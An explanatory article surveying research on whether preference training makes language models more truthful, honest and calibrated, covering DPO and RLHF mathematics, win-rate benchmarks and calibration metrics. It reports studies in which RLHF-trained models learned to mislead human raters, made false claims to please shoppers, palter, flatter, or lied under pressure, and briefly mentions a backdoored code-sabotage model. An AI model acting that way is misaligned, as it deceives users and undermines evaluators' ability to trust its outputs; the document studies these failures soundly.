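# Does training language models on preferences make them more honest and better calibrated?

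## What are preference optimization, win rates, honesty and calibration?

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer that was picked. Most chat assistants have gone through some version of it. People and automated judges tend to prefer the resulting answers, often by a wide margin. The evidence is mixed on the separate questions of whether those answers are also truer, whether the model reports what it internally treats as true, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

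Some of the confusion arises because researchers use "honest", "truthful" and "calibrated" for different measurements, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. The term "preference training" is also imprecise, because an assistant goes through several kinds of training and people often credit or blame the wrong one.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the objective as maximum likelihood, which means that training raises the probability the model assigns to real text. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, each given the tokens before it. The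 objective doesn't distinguish true text from false, so a model that has learned the web well has also learned its errors and roughly how common they are. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be aware of the misconception but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers on the subject, so later training has to select which of the claims it has learned it should assert.

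The first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers to prompts, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The examples once came mostly from people but now come largely from other models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. It reports about 2.3 million SFT examples for the smaller of the two reasoning models. Imitation is limited because it shows the model only what to copy, never what to avoid.

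In preference optimization, each training example is a prompt with two answers, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict which answer was chosen, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model trains on the pairs themselves. Ettinger and colleagues found that a model can learn from the contrast between two answers even when imitating the better one doesn't help. Their reasoning model got worse after further SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B, a strong outside model, but improved when they trained it on pairs of those same answers and much poorer ones.

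The preferences used in training often no longer come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the preference pairs for Olmo 3 were made. For part of the data, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. Another 125,000 pairs had no judge. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, wrote every rejected one. These pairs rest on the assumption that the bigger model writes the better answer. That usually holds, but the chosen answers also carry any habits the bigger model has.

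Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually comes last. The model writes answers and a program checks them. In Ettinger and colleagues' setup for Olmo 3, the program compares mathematics answers with a reference solution and returns 1 or 0, and it runs tests on code. The same stage also includes ordinary chat prompts, which a judge model scores between 0 and 1. A model described as having had only RLVR after preference optimization may therefore well have had more preference training during the RLVR stage.

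The order of the training stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the versions that the developers of three open model families released after each stage. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 go from SFT to DPO to RLVR, Apertus 1.5 puts reinforcement learning before DPO, and one line of Olmo 3 skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. Some developers add on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model provides the training signal on them. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats it as a third stage alongside SFT and RLVR. Comparing a pretrained model with the finished assistant measures the combined effect of all the stages between them, so researchers need the intermediate versions to attribute a change in truthfulness or calibration to the preference stage.

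### The mathematics of a comparison

The usual model of comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has a long history in ranking sports teams. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and it turns two scores into the probability that the first answer wins:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both answers changes nothing. Comparisons therefore carry no information about absolute quality, so two false answers can have the same scores as two true ones.

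A reward model is a network that outputs the score r. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the data, where w marks the winning answer and l the losing one, so the network learns to score winners above losers by a margin that roughly reflects how strongly the choices favor them. Sports teams play each other many times, but a given answer may appear in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore asks what the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model represents when each pair of prompt and answer counts as a player, though people still use the model in practice.

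RLHF then trains the language model, which the literature calls a policy and writes as π, to maximize

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, normally the one that came out of SFT. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved. To compute it, take the answers that the trained model gives, work out for each the logarithm of how much more probable it has become than it was under π₀, and average. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The factor β sets the price of moving, so a small β means strong optimization. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging a price at all. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

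This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities still add up to one. Real training only approximates this formula, but it is the best single guide to what preference optimization does.

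Suppose a starting model is asked whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. It answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no", which is correct, 20% of the time. If the reward model scores "no" one point higher, the share of "no" rises to 40% at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. If the raters behind the reward model instead prefer "yes" by one point, perhaps because they find it more charming, the share of "yes" rises to 92% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.5. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the result only through r, to the extent that the raters could tell which answer was true and cared about it.

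(A warning about notation for anyone who goes to the originals: Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write β for the inverse of this quantity, so that in their formulas a larger β means stronger optimization.)

DPO follows from the closed-form solution by solving it for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z, and putting that into the Bradley-Terry model, where Z cancels because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. What remains is a loss that contains only the probabilities of the two language models:

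loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)] )

averaged over all pairs. No reward model is necessary, and the policy need not generate any text during training. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the step is larger for pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order.

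The loss measures movement relative to the starting model, which is not quite the same as getting the answer right. In the Great Wall example at β = 1, "no" doubles its share and the loss falls, yet the trained model still says "yes" 60% of the time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the optimal policy favours the preferred answer only if the starting model's log-ratio of preferred to rejected answer exceeds −(r_w − r_l)/β. In the example the log-ratio is −1.39 and the threshold is −1, so the condition fails; at β = 0.5 the threshold drops to −2 and the condition holds. They conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the condition holds, which seems a strong claim, since the algebra above works in either case. Either way, a falling DPO loss does not show that the model now gives the better answer more often than the worse one.

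DPO has many variants. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a fixed target, which keeps the model from pushing probabilities to extremes. ORPO merges the preference term into SFT. SimPO drops the starting model from the formula and uses the average log-probability per token.

### What a win rate counts

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. It depends on the prompts, the opposing model and the judge, and the well-known benchmarks differ in all three.

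AlpacaEval uses 805 fixed instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early public demo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, times 100, so a model compared with itself gets 50%. Because judges favour long answers, Dubois and colleagues added a correction. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. Most recent papers report this length-controlled figure.

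Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 real user prompts, had a model rate them for qualities such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and kept 500. The judge first writes its own solution, then rates its preference between the tested model's answer and a baseline answer on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and a Bradley-Terry fit converts the resulting 1,000 judgments per model into a win rate.

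In public arenas, people judge the answers. On the largest, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and votes between named models do not count towards the ranking. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the leaderboard, uses the Bradley-Terry model for its original purpose of rating competitors. It fits one rating per model and has an extension that adjusts for style. The data company Scale AI runs a similar, competing arena, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) lists controls for length, formatting and loading time. Ratings can be converted back to win rates. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

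Voters on Arena can also declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyses the votes, counts a tie as half a win for each side and leaves out the "both bad" votes. This is reasonable for a ranking, but it discards the only votes that judge the answers' absolute quality.

Automated benchmarks are validated against the human votes. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between their length-controlled score and Chatbot Arena, and Li and colleagues report a similar level of agreement. These results show that the benchmarks predict well which model people will like. Agreement with human votes reflects accuracy only where people notice errors and mark them down, and researchers have studied separately how often they do.

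Tests of literal instruction-following are a different thing, though papers often print them in the next row of the same table. IFEval, the best known, asks for things that a short program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or the absence of commas. No judge has to like the answer. Ettinger and colleagues report both kinds of score after each stage for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct:

| | after SFT | after DPO | after RLVR |
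|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFEval, constraints satisfied | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| MATH, problems solved | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |

DPO raised the win rate by more than 27 points but changed the IFEval score by only 0.4, well within the noise between runs. RLVR then lowered the win rate by ten points while mathematics scores kept improving. When the same team trained a smaller model with reinforcement learning on IFEval-style constraints alone, higher IFEval scores went with lower AlpacaEval scores. So a higher win rate is weak evidence that a model is better at doing what the user literally asked, even though the two are closely related, and there is no reason to assume it is stronger evidence that the model's answers are true.

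### Truthfulness, factuality, honesty and sycophancy

In the earlier Great Wall example, a user says she has always known that the wall is visible from the Moon and asks whether that is right. The wall is not visible from the Moon. The four answers below are bad for different reasons.

| The model's answer | What is true of the model | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it is." | It picked up the folklore in pretraining and tells everyone the same | Truthfulness |
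| "No", then a construction date and an astronaut's remark | It invented both details | Factuality |
| "Experts are divided on this." | Internally it treats the claim as false | Honesty |
| "You're right, it is!" | It says "no" when a user asks without stating a belief | Sycophancy |

Truthfulness is whether what the model says is true, and benchmarks for it concentrate on falsehoods that many people believe. Factuality is how much of what the model presents as fact has support, including the obscure details in a long answer. The second answer passes a truthfulness test but fails a factuality test. A model can get better at avoiding common misconceptions and still invent more details, just because its answers have become longer.

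A model is honest to the extent that its answers match what it internally treats as true. The first answer is wrong but honest. Honesty is the hardest of the four to measure because researchers have to establish what the model treats as true without assuming its answers are honest. They train small classifiers on its internal activations or compare its answers across situations with different incentives, but the results of both methods are open to dispute.

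Sycophancy means favouring what the user believes or wants to hear over what is accurate. It takes several forms, including flattery. The table shows sycophantic agreement, in which the model endorses a false claim because the user made it, or drops a correct answer because the user pushed back. The first and last answers have the same content, so telling them apart requires asking the question again without the user's opinion.

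Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy using a set of prompts in which the user states or implies something false. A(x, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly answer y to prompt x endorses the false claim, and a model's sycophancy is the average of A over those prompts and the model's answers. They distinguish sycophancy from incompetence, meaning errors that appear even when the user has signalled no view. The average alone does not fully separate the two, since a model that would make the same false claim without the user's influence would also score high. Comparing the results with answers to a neutral version of each question, or with the same model before training, addresses this problem.

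Sycophantic agreement is usually also dishonest if the model still internally treats the claim as false. But a user's confident statement might change what the model treats as true, making its answer sycophantic but honest.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Confidence can be semantic or stated. If someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and eight answers mean "Canberra", however worded, its semantic confidence in that answer is 80%. If it adds that it is 95% sure, its stated confidence is 95%. The two can differ, and training can change one without changing the other.

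There are three standard measures, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, define all of them.

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), we sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a model answers ten questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets seven right, all ten answers fall into one bin and the ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. If it had stated 70% each time, the ECE would be 0.

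The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. If a model states 90% confidence in each of ten answers and gets seven right, each right answer contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for a total of 2.50 and a Brier score of 0.25. If it states 70% instead, the contributions are 0.09 and 0.49, and the score is 0.21. When the true chance of being right is 0.7, a stated confidence of q has an expected score of 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is lowest at q = 0.7. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and some researchers now use such rules as training rewards.

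AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Both versions of the model above get 0.5, the same as chance, because each states the same confidence for every answer, which doesn't help the user decide which three to throw out. If the model had instead stated 95% on the seven right answers and 85% on the three wrong ones, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its ECE would be 0.29, worse than before. Which model is better calibrated depends on what the user needs. The last one would suit someone who wants to filter out errors, but not someone who has to decide whether to act on a single answer.

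Any training that raises accuracy in an overconfident model will also lower its ECE. If the accuracy of the model that always states 90% rises from 70% to 85%, its ECE drops from 0.20 to 0.05, even though it still states 90% for every answer and is no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

This happened when Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They asked the model to state its confidence before and after training. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE improved from 0.53 to 0.37, but AUROC fell from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.50, which is chance. The Brier score after training was also 0.37, which equals the share of wrong answers and is the score a model gets if it always states 100% confidence. Before training, the average stated confidence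 was about 93% (the accuracy of 0.40 plus the gap of 0.53), assuming the model was overconfident throughout. So the model was already far too confident and became more so, and its ECE improved because more of its answers were correct.

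## Do preferred answers mislead the people who prefer them?

A judge comparing two answers can see at once which one is longer, better laid out and more confidently worded. Finding out which one is true takes time and often requires knowledge the judge lacks. Preference optimization can therefore raise a win rate by making answers better or by making them look better, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone.

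### What judges reward besides quality

Length is the easiest of these features to measure. Dubois and colleagues added one sentence to the prompts of several models, asking for either as much detail or as few words as possible. The AlpacaEval win rate of GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's baseline, fell from 50% to 22.9% with the concise instruction and rose to 64.3% with the detailed one, although the model's knowledge was the same each time. The detailed instruction also raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, slightly above GPT-4's 23.6% without the instruction.

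Their length correction narrows GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across the whole leaderboard, it moved an older GPT-4 that wrote short answers up 20 places, and the models that dropped furthest were open models trained with RLHF, as one would expect if the training had exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

Without the correction, AlpacaEval also agrees slightly less well with Chatbot Arena's human votes (a rank correlation of 0.94), so the automated judge favored length more than people do. But people favor length too, so agreement with their votes can't show that the bias is gone. Lambert says in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF that average users read longer answers as more thorough and trustworthy.

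Better formatting similarly raises an answer's win rate without making its statements more accurate. Lambert shows answers from three open models before and after DPO, on the same 16 prompts. The SFT versions tend to write one long block of prose, while the DPO versions keep the same facts but put a definition first and add headers and numbered lists. These changes help readers, so a judge can reasonably prefer the DPO versions.

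Tuning a model to voters' preferences can greatly improve its public ranking. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on Chatbot Arena. The ranked model was an experimental variant tuned for Arena's voters, and its answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. When Arena later ranked the version Meta had released, it placed far down the list.

Lambert also lists confident-sounding answers as a typical result of over-optimization, training so hard on a reward model that its scores keep rising after the answers stop improving. But Lambert gives no measurement for tone, and there is less evidence on it than on length.

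Developers can also correct for length during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, replace the reward r(x, y) with r(x, y) − ω|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and ω is the penalty per token. In the closed-form solution for RLHF, this multiplies an answer's probability by exp(−ω|y|/β), before normalization. At β = 0.1 and ω = 0.001, an answer with 100 additional tokens needs 0.1 more reward to offset the penalty. Without that additional reward, its probability relative to the shorter answer falls to 37% of what it would have been without the penalty. Their version of DPO includes the difference in length in the loss. When the chosen answer is longer, its length already accounts for part of the preference, so training changes the model less.

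A penalty like this deals with length and nothing else. A short, confident, nicely formatted falsehood gets through untouched.

### Do judges notice errors?

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) changed the Arena-Hard judge's instructions so that it rated each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness as well as overall. They compared these ratings across models, mostly versions of Llama 3 8B with different post-training. Averaged over four judge models, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

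This doesn't prove that judges prefer answers only for their style. The same judge produced all the ratings, and it may give high marks on everything to an answer it prefers. A correlation of 0.88 also isn't low, and "correctness" here means what the judge rated as correct.

Their other experiment is more informative because they changed the facts by hand. They took the answers of the best-scoring model and altered one important claim in each, for example by turning "always" into "never". The model's score fell by 13%. For comparison, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite the original answers with the facts intact. Making the answers repetitive cost 8%, compressing them as far as possible cost 63%, and giving them an obnoxious, sarcastic tone cost 96%. So the judge punished a rude truth about seven times as heavily as a polite error. (The judge in this test was also GPT-4o mini, a small model from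 2024. A stronger judge would probably catch more of the errors.)

Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, correlate at 0.94 with each other, but Arena-Hard correlates at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. Chatbot Arena's human votes correlate more strongly with them, at 0.65 and 0.68. Eight models is a small sample, but Arena-Hard's automated judge seems to give less weight to substance than human voters do.

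### Approval without correctness

A careless judge is a bigger problem once a model trains on its verdicts, because the model can learn to make the errors that the judge misses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, reading comprehension, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to imitate human arguments, then applied RLHF in two separate runs. One run used a reward model trained on people's ratings of such arguments, and the other used one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and they could consult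 the passage.

In the second task, a coding model of the same size wrote Python programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they simulated a hurried rater. Raters in a pilot had relied on two or three simple tests of their own per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest official tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as human verdicts did with one another (0.63). Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write tests.

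Both groups earned more money when they were right, which is more than anyone offers Arena's voters. Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs, but the raters' verdicts changed a great deal:

| Training run | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
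| Reading, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With two options to choose from, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin.

If correctness stays constant, the changes in approval and in raters' error rate show roughly how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approving another wrong answer raises both rates, while approving another right answer raises approval and lowers the error rate. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all of the new approval went to wrong programs. In the run with Arena votes, about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in approval went to wrong answers.

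The raters spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazy. The programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and more likely to pass the kind of test a rater writes. One wrong program from after RLHF passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. For the same problem, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test its rater tried. In the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the later version's was more convincing.

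Wen and colleagues also ran the same training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness went up, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptances increased far less. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

These results are limited because the models were small ones from 2023, and three minutes was little time for passages that would take about fifteen minutes to read in full. The programming result strictly concerns weak tests rather than preferences, though weak tests also matter to developers who rely on RLVR.

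The experiment also does not show that the models were dishonest, since a model that argues for a wrong answer may itself treat that answer as right. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong outputs from the model's internal activations, using a method that works almost perfectly on a model trained to sabotage code when a trigger appears. The method did little better than guessing on their own models. The activations may have contained no sign of the errors, or the method may have tested for the wrong sign.

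### Indifference to the truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied honesty more directly in *Machine Bullshit*. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it.

They turn this into a number by collecting two things for each statement: the model's internal belief p, a probability between 0 and 1 that the statement is true, and its explicit claim y, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The index is

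BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, its average belief is 0.5 for both the claims it asserts and those it denies, so r is 0 and the index is 1. If it denies the first two and asserts the others, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because a consistent liar isn't indifferent. The sign of r separates liars from honest speakers.

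In the main experiment, a user who can see only the prices of three products asks a shopping assistant for one with a particular feature. The assistant has private information on whether the cheapest product has the feature, lacks it or has no entry for it. Liang and colleagues compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When there was no entry, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When the feature was listed as absent, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. After RLHF, users gave more than 80% of the answers the top rating.

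The index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly stopped reporting the facts, rather than become much more confused about them. That conclusion depends on how they measure belief. They ask the model the question in multiple-choice form and take the probability of the first token of its reply. Because this is still the trained model's own output, the claim about beliefs is less secure than the claim about false statements, which they could check against the product data.

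They also used an AI judge to count four kinds of misleading language, including paltering, which means saying true things in order to mislead. Paltering increased by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios, and its estimated harm to users, measured by what they chose, nearly doubled. These counts are weaker evidence because human raters hardly agreed with one another on what belonged in each category, although the AI judge matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time. Paltering also increased much less outside shopping, by 7.9% on a set of 2,400 varied advice scenarios and 4.1% on political questions.

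### The contrary evidence

In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) concluded the opposite, that RLHF improves both honesty and helpfulness.

In the main experiment, the model plays a guide for tourists picking mushrooms. Each color and pattern adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's tastiness, and only the guide knows these values. The guide can make one statement, such as "Spots are +1". The statement is honest if the value is right, and helpful if it leads the tourists to a tastier mushroom. A statement can have one quality without the other. For example, if spots are worth +1, "Spots are +2" is false but may still lead the tourists to the best mushroom. There are five values to choose from, so a guide that picked one at random would tell the truth 20% of the time.

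Liu and colleagues compared two pretrained models with the chat versions that their developers released. The share of true statements rose from 41% to 59% for Llama 2 70B and from 63% to 91% for Mixtral 8x7B. The share of helpful statements also rose, from 51% to 74% for Llama 2 70B and from 61% to 72% for Mixtral 8x7B.

The gain in honesty nearly vanished when the models reasoned before answering. The share of true statements then rose only from 56% to 57% for Llama 2 and from 55% to 57% for Mixtral, while the share of helpful ones rose from 87% to 94% for Llama 2 and from 60% to 83% for Mixtral. Most of the chat models' false statements helped the tourist, and for Mixtral that share rose from 48% to 81%. Some people would want such white lies from a tour guide, but they don't make the models more honest.

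In a second experiment, the models had to choose between making a given statement and staying silent. Of the statements that the pretrained Mixtral chose to make, 30% were true, compared with 76% for the chat version. The pretrained Llama 2 made every statement and so scored 31%, the share of true statements in the set. The pretrained Mixtral was therefore choosing without regard to the truth, which made it a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense before any preference training. Much of what post-training added may have been the ability to do the task at all.

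### Why the experiments disagree

| | Wen and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Same model after SFT and after RLHF | Same model before and after RLHF | Pretrained model and released chat model |
| Where the truth is | The model must work it out | In the prompt, hidden from the user | In the prompt, hidden from the tourist |
| What training rewarded | Approval, or passing two simple tests | Immediate satisfaction | The developers' general post-training |
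| Main test | The task used in training | A shopping task like the one in training | A task unrelated to training |

Liang et al. and Liu et al. both put the truth in the prompt but got opposite results, so its presence there can't explain the difference.

The results differ partly because the studies started from different models. Liu and colleagues started from models that had never been trained to hold a conversation, so supervised fine-tuning may account for all of the improvement they found, and preference optimization may have had no benefit or even done some harm. Wen and colleagues isolated the effect of preference optimization.

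The reward probably matters more. In the shopping task, a false "yes" earns a reward because the user is happy at first and only later finds out that the answer was false. Nobody had rewarded Llama 2 or Mixtral for lying about mushrooms. The small increases that Liang and colleagues found outside the shopping task also fit this explanation, since the damage was greatest where training had rewarded false answers.

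How often the preferred answers are correct also matters. Ettinger and colleagues' DPO stage raised Olmo 3's mathematics score as well as its win rate, and Lambert reports gains in mathematics and coding from the same stage in the Tülu 3 models. Preference training can teach a model to give correct answers if the people or models judging those answers can tell which are correct. When they can't, they will probably be misled, as Wen and colleagues' raters were. A higher win rate is therefore weak evidence of honesty, especially on questions that the judge couldn't have answered alone.

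### Testing honesty apart from accuracy

A model can do better on most tests of honesty just by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this flaw by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie.

Each of the 1,500 examples centers on a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first gets a pressure prompt, a realistic request in which telling the truth would conflict with some goal. It then gets the question three times in neutral form, along with two related questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A judge model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares the positions. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief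 contradicts the facts. On a sample of 150 examples, the final verdicts matched hand labels 86.4% of the time.

Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models, none newer than early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The negative correlation is partly due to the scoring, which counts evasion and the lack of a consistent belief as not lying. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13.1% of cases, largely because it seldom had a clear belief to contradict. When cases where a model had no belief are excluded, the correlation is weaker but still negative.

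They infer that differences in honesty come more from design choices and fine-tuning than from what models learn in pretraining. That is plausible, but they tested only finished assistants and did not compare any model before and after preference training. Their results therefore don't show whether the preference stage raised the lying rate, lowered it or had no effect on it. An increase or a decrease would make sense, because preference data might teach a model to carry out a dishonest request more readily or to refuse it.

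The public versions of Olmo 3 after SFT, DPO and RLVR would allow a direct test. The test would have to count only propositions on which the model holds a consistent belief at every stage. Otherwise, a model whose beliefs had only become more consistent could appear to lie more.

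## Does preference training make answers more truthful?

In 2024, two research groups trained models on preferences and tested them on the same truthfulness benchmark. Truthfulness was among the scores that rose most in one study, but it fell by 25% on average in the other. Both groups used Anthropic's HH dataset, in which people picked the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. Most of the conflict between the results disappears when we separate the training stages, but a tension remains between rejecting popular myths and keeping long answers free of errors.

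### What TruthfulQA measures

Both groups used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions in 38 categories. Each question invites a false answer that many people believe. One asks whether more people are alive today than have died in the past. (The dead are well ahead.)

Researchers score it in two ways. In the generation version, the model writes its own answer, and trained classifiers judge whether the answer is true and whether it is informative. An answer such as "I have no comment" is true but uninformative, so researchers usually report the share of answers that are both. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks an answer from a list.

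A model can improve on these questions without learning any new facts. Its pretraining data usually contains both the myth and the correction, so the right answer already has a fair probability and preference training only has to raise it. In the Great Wall example, a one-point lead in reward raised the correct answer from 20% to 65% at β = 0.5. If a model gives an obscure person's correct birth year 0.1% of the time, the same lead raises that to only 0.7%. The reward model would also need to have learned the year to score it higher.

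Myths are probably also easier to correct through preference training because they resemble one another. A model can learn from a modest number of comparisons to doubt claims that sound like folklore, and this general habit helps with hundreds of TruthfulQA questions, whereas no such habit helps with birth years.

### Fourteen preference datasets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 already fine-tuned (SFT) on a broad mix of instructions. They ran DPO on it 14 times, with different preference data each time, and scored the models' generated answers to TruthfulQA questions.

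| Preference data | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 56.6 | 55.4 | 44.2 |
| UltraFeedback, separate ratings averaged | 69.3 | 55.3 | 52.8 |
| Nectar | 68.2 | 55.3 | 47.8 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | 67.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| StackExchange | 67.4 | 55.7 | 44.6 |
| HH | 65.6 | 54.7 | 45.4 |
| SHP-2 | 62.2 | 55.4 | 45.6 |
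| HelpSteer | 60.3 | 55.2 | 45.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 58.5 | 55.4 | 50.8 |
| Orca pairs | 57.9 | 55.5 | 46.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | 57.7 | 55.3 | 46.3 |
| Capybara | 57.5 | 55.2 | 46.1 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 56.7 | 55.7 | 50.7 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | 56.1 | 55.3 | 44.5 |
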